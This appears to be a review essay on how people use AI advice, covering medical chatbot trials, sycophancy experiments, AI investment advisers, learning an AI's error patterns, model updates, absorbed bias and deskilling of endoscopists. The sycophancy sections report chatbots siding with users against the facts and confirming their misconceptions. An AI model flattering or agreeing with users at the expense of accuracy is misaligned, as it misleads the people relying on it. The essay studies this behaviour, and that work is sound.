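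Muting also applied to every topic at once, so a team that silenced an AI after a run of music questions lost its help with literature and military history, where the AIs did well. Gor and colleagues recommend letting people switch an AI on or off by topic, which would bring their choices closer to the case-by-case rule.

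## Advice given in conversation

A chatbot's user chooses what to tell it, what to ask and which part of the answer to use, whereas an X-ray tool receives the whole image and gives the same figure whoever is looking. Suppose the owner of a coughing dog consults a chatbot. He forgets to mention that the dog fainted last week, and he asks whether the cough could be an allergy, which steers the reply towards allergies. If heart disease comes third in a list of four possibilities, he may not read that far. He could end up with poor advice from a chatbot that would have given a vet good advice about the same dog.

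### What gets lost between user and chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, led from the University of Oxford, that measured these losses with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

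Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

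The conversations show where the relevant conditions disappeared:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The average fell by about 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer. Teaching people to describe their symptoms better would address only the first drop.

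The second loss occurred partly because people couldn't tell which suggestions were good. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Their lists were also shorter, which gave them fewer chances to include a relevant condition.

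Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and in seven of those the user supplied more later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Several users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbots correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

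Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients, so the researchers repeated the trial with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

The participants had no symptoms themselves, and a frightened patient might describe real ones either more or less carefully than they did. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues point out that a more knowledgeable model could also widen the gap between how well it does alone and how well people do with its help.

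### Doctors using chatbots

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, found that doctors got almost no benefit from access to GPT-4, even though less information should be lost when the user is a doctor, who knows which facts matter. In late 2023, 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

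Goh and colleagues suggested that the wording of the prompts might explain the gap, since they had refined their own before testing GPT-4 alone. They proposed training doctors to write prompts or giving them ready-made ones. The scoring may also have contributed, because doctors earned points for listing up to three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. A language model writes this out in seconds, while a doctor with about nine minutes per case may leave out things she knows. The trial was too small to show whether GPT-4 helped doctors with the final diagnosis.

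A later trial in Pakistan had a much better result. According to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran it, 58 doctors took part, and those with GPT-4o scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for those without it. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating the output.

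In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the researchers randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI after all of them had finished the training course. The trial therefore shows that access to AI helped trained doctors, but it does not show that the training made the difference. The doctors without AI also scored far lower than their American counterparts, which may have left more room for improvement.

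Medical students also benefited from AI in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026). Everett and colleagues designed the GPT-4 system in *From Tool to Teammate* in response to the disappointing result of 2024. Doctors gained from AI in the Everett trial and in the GPT-5 trial on kidney disease, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, gives too gloomy a picture because it describes the trial by Goh and colleagues as the only randomised one on open-ended diagnosis. There is now decent evidence that AI improves people's diagnoses, but doctors in both the GPT-4 and GPT-5 trials still scored lower than the AI alone.

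### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post they used, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

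A sycophantic reply rests partly on the user's own opinion, so someone who treats it as independent evidence counts that opinion twice. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that this can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly from what she sees.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 60% chance that a company is sound, and asks a chatbot for five news items about it. For a sound company, 80% of the news is favourable, and for an unsound one, 40%. Each favourable item should therefore double the odds that the company is sound (80/40), and each unfavourable item should divide them by three (20/60). If the company is unsound, a chatbot that picks items at random will typically return two favourable items and three unfavourable ones:

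new odds = (0.6/0.4) × 2² × (1/3)³ = 0.22

That is a probability of 18%, so she rightly changes her mind. A sycophantic chatbot picks items as though she were right, and typically returns four favourable items and one unfavourable one:

new odds = (0.6/0.4) × 2⁴ × (1/3) = 8

She is now 89% sure, and she would be just as sure if the company really were sound. Her only mistake was assuming the items were a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths prove that users in this position get no closer to the truth on average, though each tends to become more certain.

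They tested this on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1 then gave them another example.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
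|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. In another group, where the researchers told the chatbot to praise people's thinking, 11.8% found the rule. The harm therefore seems to come more from the choice of examples than from the flattery. But the random examples came from researchers who already knew the rule, and a chatbot answering a real question can't draw on examples like those.

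A chatbot's agreement can also spoil longer pieces of work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students with some knowledge of machine learning repaired two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. They asked each chatbot about the same number of questions that contained a misconception, and relied on both equally often. Most students (71%) said they noticed no difference between the two, and students rated them similarly for helpfulness and reliability.

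The sample was small and results varied a lot between students. The experiment also made sycophancy matter more than it usually would, because students had to write down their hypotheses before they opened the chat. In pilot tests, people who just asked what was wrong with the code revealed little about their beliefs, so the two chatbots behaved alike.

Cheng and colleagues studied decisions about the user's own conduct. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with either an agreeing chatbot or a more critical one. After eight exchanges, people with the agreeing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people with the critical one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read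 a single reply. A warmer tone made no significant difference to these judgements, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply.

These experiments had no group without advice, so the agreeing chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, or the critical one may have made them less sure. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts. In the imagined disputes, other people had judged the character the participant played to be in the wrong, so the case that agreement made people's judgements worse is stronger there. All three experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether anyone apologised.

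### Investors who steer their adviser

Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* describes a May 2026 study in which Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman obtained the records of 3,141 conversations between investors and an AI investment adviser built on ChatGPT models. The conversations took place from February to June 2024. The adviser recommended 4,535 portfolios, and investors bought about 10% of them with real money.

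The researchers judged each portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, which measures how much extra return it earned for the risk:

Sharpe ratio = (portfolio's return − return on a safe investment) / volatility of the portfolio's returns

A portfolio that beats the safe investment by 8 percentage points with a volatility of 16 points has a ratio of 0.5. If the investor asks for fewer and riskier shares, and volatility rises to 20 points with no gain in return, the ratio falls to 0.4.

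In the study, each additional message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower Sharpe ratio over the next two quarters, and naming a particular share was associated with a 9.5% lower one. Returns were no worse, but risk was higher. The last portfolio in a long conversation consistently did worse than the first. Investors also tended to buy the riskier of the portfolios they were offered.

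The association doesn't prove that steering caused the worse results, because nobody assigned investors at random to send more or fewer messages. People who like risk may also enjoy discussing shares, and would have ended up with risky portfolios anyway. Comparing the first and last portfolios within a conversation partly answers this objection, since the investor is the same. But people may keep talking because they want more risk than the first portfolio offered, so the last one may suit them better despite its lower ratio. Someone with most of her savings in a broad fund might reasonably use the adviser for a small gamble, which would look like a failure if judged by the ratio. The results also cover only one market period. A stronger test would let a random half of investors revise their portfolios and give the rest the first recommendation.

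Sycophancy could still be part of the explanation. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs* (Sabat, 2026) describes AI replies to investors as a mixture of learned optimism about shares and a response to the user's own view. *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research* (LeCompte) summarises an online experiment by Damm and colleagues that links chatbots to more confirmation-seeking and to more people investing in shares. In the platform's records, investors were also more likely to buy when the AI's wording was more optimistic.

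### When persuasion helps

A chatbot that can talk a mistaken user round can also talk a correct user out of the right answer. Suppose it persuades people in the same share of disagreements, *s*, whether it is right or wrong. The cases where both are right or both are wrong don't change, so

change in accuracy = s × (chatbot's accuracy − user's accuracy)

Suppose a user is right 60% of the time and, when she and a chatbot disagree, switches to its answer half the time, whether or not it is right. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises by 15 percentage points. If it is right 40% of the time, her accuracy falls by 10 points. More persuasive wording makes her switch more often, which increases both the gain from a good chatbot and the loss from a bad one.

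The formula assumes that users can't tell good arguments from bad ones. That is too pessimistic, but perhaps only slightly, given how often people in the earlier experiments deferred to faulty chatbots. The formula also shows how sycophancy reduces the gain from advice. If the 90% chatbot adopts the user's answer in half of their disagreements, and is only as persuasive as before in the rest, the gain drops from 15 points to 7.5.

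### Changing the chatbot or changing the user

Users can protect themselves by describing the facts before giving an opinion, or by giving no opinion. The dog's owner would do better to list the symptoms and ask what could cause them than to ask whether it is an allergy. The pilot tests by Bo and colleagues suggest that this removes much of the chatbot's opportunity to agree. But people have to remember to do it, and most of the students hadn't noticed anything wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), about an AI literacy course, warns that students may defer to a chatbot's feedback without realising that it depends on their own earlier answers.

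Experience may help a little, since the agreeing chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often. The evidence for formal training is weaker. The Pakistan trial didn't test it, and other trained doctors still followed wrong advice. Doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* did better when they saw other models' ratings of each recommendation, which give the user a second opinion she doesn't have to ask for.

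Changing the chatbot protects people who don't know they are at risk. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid argument. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% without the instructions. Its general knowledge was about the same with or without them.

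Users liked the accurate version of the chatbot less than the ordinary one. In a study of 200 people and four versions of the chatbot, users discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. They rated their trust in the accurate version at 3.73 out of 5 on average, against 4.26 for the ordinary one. They changed their opinions about equally often with both (36% and 38% of discussions), but more often became less confident with the accurate version (14% against 4%). These questions have no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether anyone's judgement improved. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

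Developers who follow user ratings therefore have a reason to keep their chatbots agreeable. The conflict between pleasing users and correcting them may be smaller than it looks, because the instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its accuracy. Bo and colleagues' correcting chatbot might praise an idea before pointing out its flaws, and students rated it about as highly as the agreeing one. But people may object more to criticism of their behaviour than of their code. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the agreeing chatbot more and preferred its replies.

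Reducing sycophancy wouldn't recover the symptoms that users leave out. Bean and colleagues want medical chatbots to ask about symptoms as a doctor would, since patients often don't know which ones matter. A chatbot that asked the dog's owner about fainting would get the missing fact even if he had never thought to mention it. Chatbots would also need to make their main conclusion hard to miss, because many participants in the Oxford trial had a relevant condition on the screen and left it out of their answer.

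## What repeated use does to trust, judgement and skill

Most experiments on AI advice last a single session, but a radiologist may use the same AI tool to read X-rays for years. In that time she can learn which of its readings to doubt, but she can also start making the same mistakes as the tool, or get worse at reading X-rays without it.

### Learning where the adviser fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a game to study how people learn when an AI makes mistakes. Online workers inspected objects on an assembly line, such as a small blue circle, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. Workers could accept the label or press a button that always gave the right one. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The true labels were random, so workers could learn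 when to trust Marvin but not how to judge the objects themselves.

If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a worker who accepts every label earns nothing on average, because 20 losses of 16 cents cancel out 80 gains of 4 cents. A worker who knows exactly which objects Marvin mislabels accepts only the other 80 labels and earns $3.20 per hundred objects.

On average, workers got closer to the best possible score as they played. In one game, Marvin, the AI adviser, was wrong about every small circle. The worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override it on those too. After one more mistake on a red circle, the worker stopped accepting Marvin's advice on small circles of any colour.

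Scores were lower when the errors followed a more complicated rule or the objects had more visible features. When Marvin made mistakes only within one group of objects, the share of workers making the best choice rose towards 100%, even if Marvin got some of that group right. The share stayed near 50% when Marvin also made mistakes outside the group, getting 85% of the group and 15% of everything else wrong.

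The payments may explain part of that failure. Accepting labels that are right 85% of the time earns an average of only 1 cent per label, so workers had less to gain from learning where Marvin was reliable. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, so the results probably overstate how well people learn.

Workers in the game saw the result of every decision, which is rare in practice. Suppose the X-ray tool misreads 30% of images of a breed that makes up 2% of a radiologist's cases, or about one image in every 170 she sees. If she learns the true diagnosis for one dog in ten, she will discover about one such error in every 1,700 images, and she would need several to notice the pattern. The tool's developer could find the pattern sooner by testing many images of each breed. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of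 AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers describe how an AI performs on particular groups of cases and show the descriptions to its users.

### When an update breaks what people have learned

An update that makes an AI more accurate can still make the human-AI pair perform worse if it changes which errors the AI makes. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, workers played 150 rounds of the same game, and the accuracy of the AI, Marvin, rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. Workers earned more after the update if it introduced no new kinds of error, but otherwise they earned less than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

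Suppose the old Marvin is right on 80 out of 100 objects, and the worker has learned to override it on the other 20. The new Marvin is right on 85, but ten of its 15 errors are among the 80 objects on which she has learned to trust its advice.

| | Labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Marvin | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New Marvin, old habits | 80 | 10 | $1.20 |
| New Marvin, pattern relearned | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

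If she takes 100 objects to change her habits, she loses $2.00 over those objects. Afterwards she gains 20 cents per hundred, so she needs another 1,000 objects to make up the loss. Until she changes her habits, no update can help her, because she already overrides Marvin wherever the old version was wrong. Even a version that was right on 98 objects would cut her earnings to $2.80 if its two errors were on objects where she trusts Marvin.

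The paper measures this with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example it is 70/80, or 0.875. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 for models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, trained first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. These scores may exaggerate the problem, since few updates multiply the training data by 25. It is also unclear exactly what the scores measure, because the paper's explanation of a score of 0, that all the new model's errors are new, doesn't match its formula.

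Developers can reduce new errors by adding a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger penalty weight, λ, makes the new model keep more of the old one's correct answers. In the researchers' tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but making them highly compatible could reduce accuracy much more.

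Chatbot users now face new models every few months, or more often. Few studies have tested whether each release sets them back as the update did in the game. Someone who never worked out where the old model failed has little to unlearn, and the benefit of a release that removes most errors may soon outweigh the effort of relearning. The people most at risk are probably those who use one model for the same task every day and have stopped checking the cases it used to get right.

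### Errors early and late

The studies of algorithm aversion found that people who have seen an algorithm err often stop using it. The timing of the errors could matter even to someone who weighs them sensibly. Suppose a radiologist initially trusts a new tool as much as if she had seen it read nine out of ten images correctly, and she will use it only while she thinks it is right at least 80% of the time. If its first two readings are wrong, her estimate falls to 9/12, or 75%, and she stops using it. If it makes the same two errors after 20 correct readings, her estimate is 29/32, or about 91%, and she keeps using it.

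Three correct readings after the early errors would bring the radiologist's estimate back to 80%, but only if she sees them. Once she ignores the tool, she gets no new evidence about it. The trivia teams had the same problem when they muted an AI for the rest of a game after one bad answer. A tool could avoid this by recording its readings even when nobody is using them, and later showing her how they compared with the confirmed diagnoses.

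This calculation treats every error alike, but one absurd mistake could reduce trust more than several ordinary ones, and trust might take longer to return. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared patterns of AI errors, so the size of any such effect is uncertain.

### Absorbing the adviser's bias

Repeated advice can also change the opinion people form before they see the advice. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder and half were happier. A first group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier then trained on those answers labelled the sets "more sad" 65% of the time.

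The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When labels contain little usable information, a program can improve its score by favouring the more common label. In a check with random labels, of which 53% were "more sad", the classifier answered "more sad" every time. When the labels were accurate but had the same slight majority of "more sad", its bias was only 3%.

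Another 50 people first judged faces alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. Their initial answers gradually moved towards the classifier's bias, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. The average across all blocks was 56.3%, an effect of 0.84 standard deviations. People who saw other people's answers showed no such shift. When the researchers told participants that the classifier was a person, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% by the last block, so people's beliefs about the source also mattered.

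Answering before seeing the advice didn't protect people from the bias. The advice on the current case can't influence their first answer, but what they learned from advice on earlier cases still can.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm was always correct, and another overstated the percentage by 25 points on average. After working with the biased one, people's own estimates were too high by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 at the start. The correct algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were larger in longer follow-ups, where the bias was about five points and the improvement was 3.6. People thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the correct one, although the two had influenced them equally.

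It is reasonable to learn from an adviser that seems better at the task, and the correct algorithm made people better judges. An adviser whose errors all go in the same direction is dangerous because people can mistake a consistent error for skill. In these two experiments, the researchers measured the change while people were still seeing the algorithm's answers, so the results don't show how long it lasts. In a third experiment, 100 people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. They picked white men more often after seeing pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Seeing neutral patterns instead had no such effect.

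A person who absorbs an AI's bias starts to make the AI's mistakes. She will agree with it more often, but her agreement is a weaker check on its advice.

### Endoscopists after routine use of AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as it plays. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied only colonoscopies done without such software, by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced it.

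*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The confidence interval for this 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and may partly reflect overreliance on AI.

Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that once the centres had the software, they decided at random which colonoscopies would use it, so doctors weren't saving it for the hardest patients. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI over those months, so a change in the patients, the season or the workload could also have lowered the detection rate.

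*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence on skill loss in only this study, but there is more. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

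| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31%, which is outside that interval. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely in Norway, though the two studies counted different growths.

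Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their colonoscopies, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, and cite a study in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when AI marked the polyps. A doctor used to waiting for the marks might at first search less thoroughly without them, then recover the habit. The software also made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegians while they had it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

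The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. All seven had about a year and a half more practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that detection without AI held steady after the software arrived. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who learned without it, but the study included only six endoscopists.

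### Judging news without the chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn to spot fake news by discussing it with a chatbot. In each of three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real. They then discussed the items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

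People's accuracy on the items they discussed rose by an average of 21 percentage points after the conversation. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. They got worse at recognising fake items, while their accuracy on real ones hardly changed.

MIT News' *Clip Fast company AI’s impact on cognitive ability* presents the 15-point fall as a decline in people's ability to detect fake news without AI. The judgements at the start of each session measure that ability better, because people made them before using the chatbot that day. They were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so people may have lost some skill or none. The 15-point fall, measured at the end of the session, could come from tiredness or from having just had help.

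The study also had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so boredom could have lowered the scores. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that such a group would help to explain the decline. Before the study began, they had also removed every news item that the chatbot got wrong, so accepting its verdict was nearly always the right choice, and people had little chance to practise catching its errors.

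The study is better evidence that the conversations taught people little. In the dots experiment, by contrast, people improved by seeing correct answers, but they made dozens of similar estimates, while the news readers discussed only 12 items, each with its own clues. How the chatbot talked may matter too. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at recognising fake items without it afterwards, but the researchers examined many correlations, and this one only just reached significance (p = 0.047).

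### Why unaided skill still matters

Even if an AI is always available, a person needs to keep the ability to work without it in order to catch its errors. Suppose an X-ray tool flags 90 of every 100 enlarged hearts, and the radiologist accepts those flags. She finds seven of the other ten herself, so together they miss three. If, after years of relying on the tool, she finds only five of those ten, they miss five.

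The pair's detection rate falls only from 97% to 95%, which a practice could easily overlook, but the number of missed cases rises by two-thirds. If the tool breaks down, she will miss 50 enlarged hearts instead of 30. In 1983, Bainbridge gave a similar warning about control-room operators.

Routine results with the tool switched on would barely show this decline. A clinic could measure it by having each radiologist read a random sample of images without the tool and comparing the results over time. Reading without the tool would also keep the radiologists in practice. To find out whether AI causes the decline, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to start using it now and others a year later, then test both groups without it at the end of that year.
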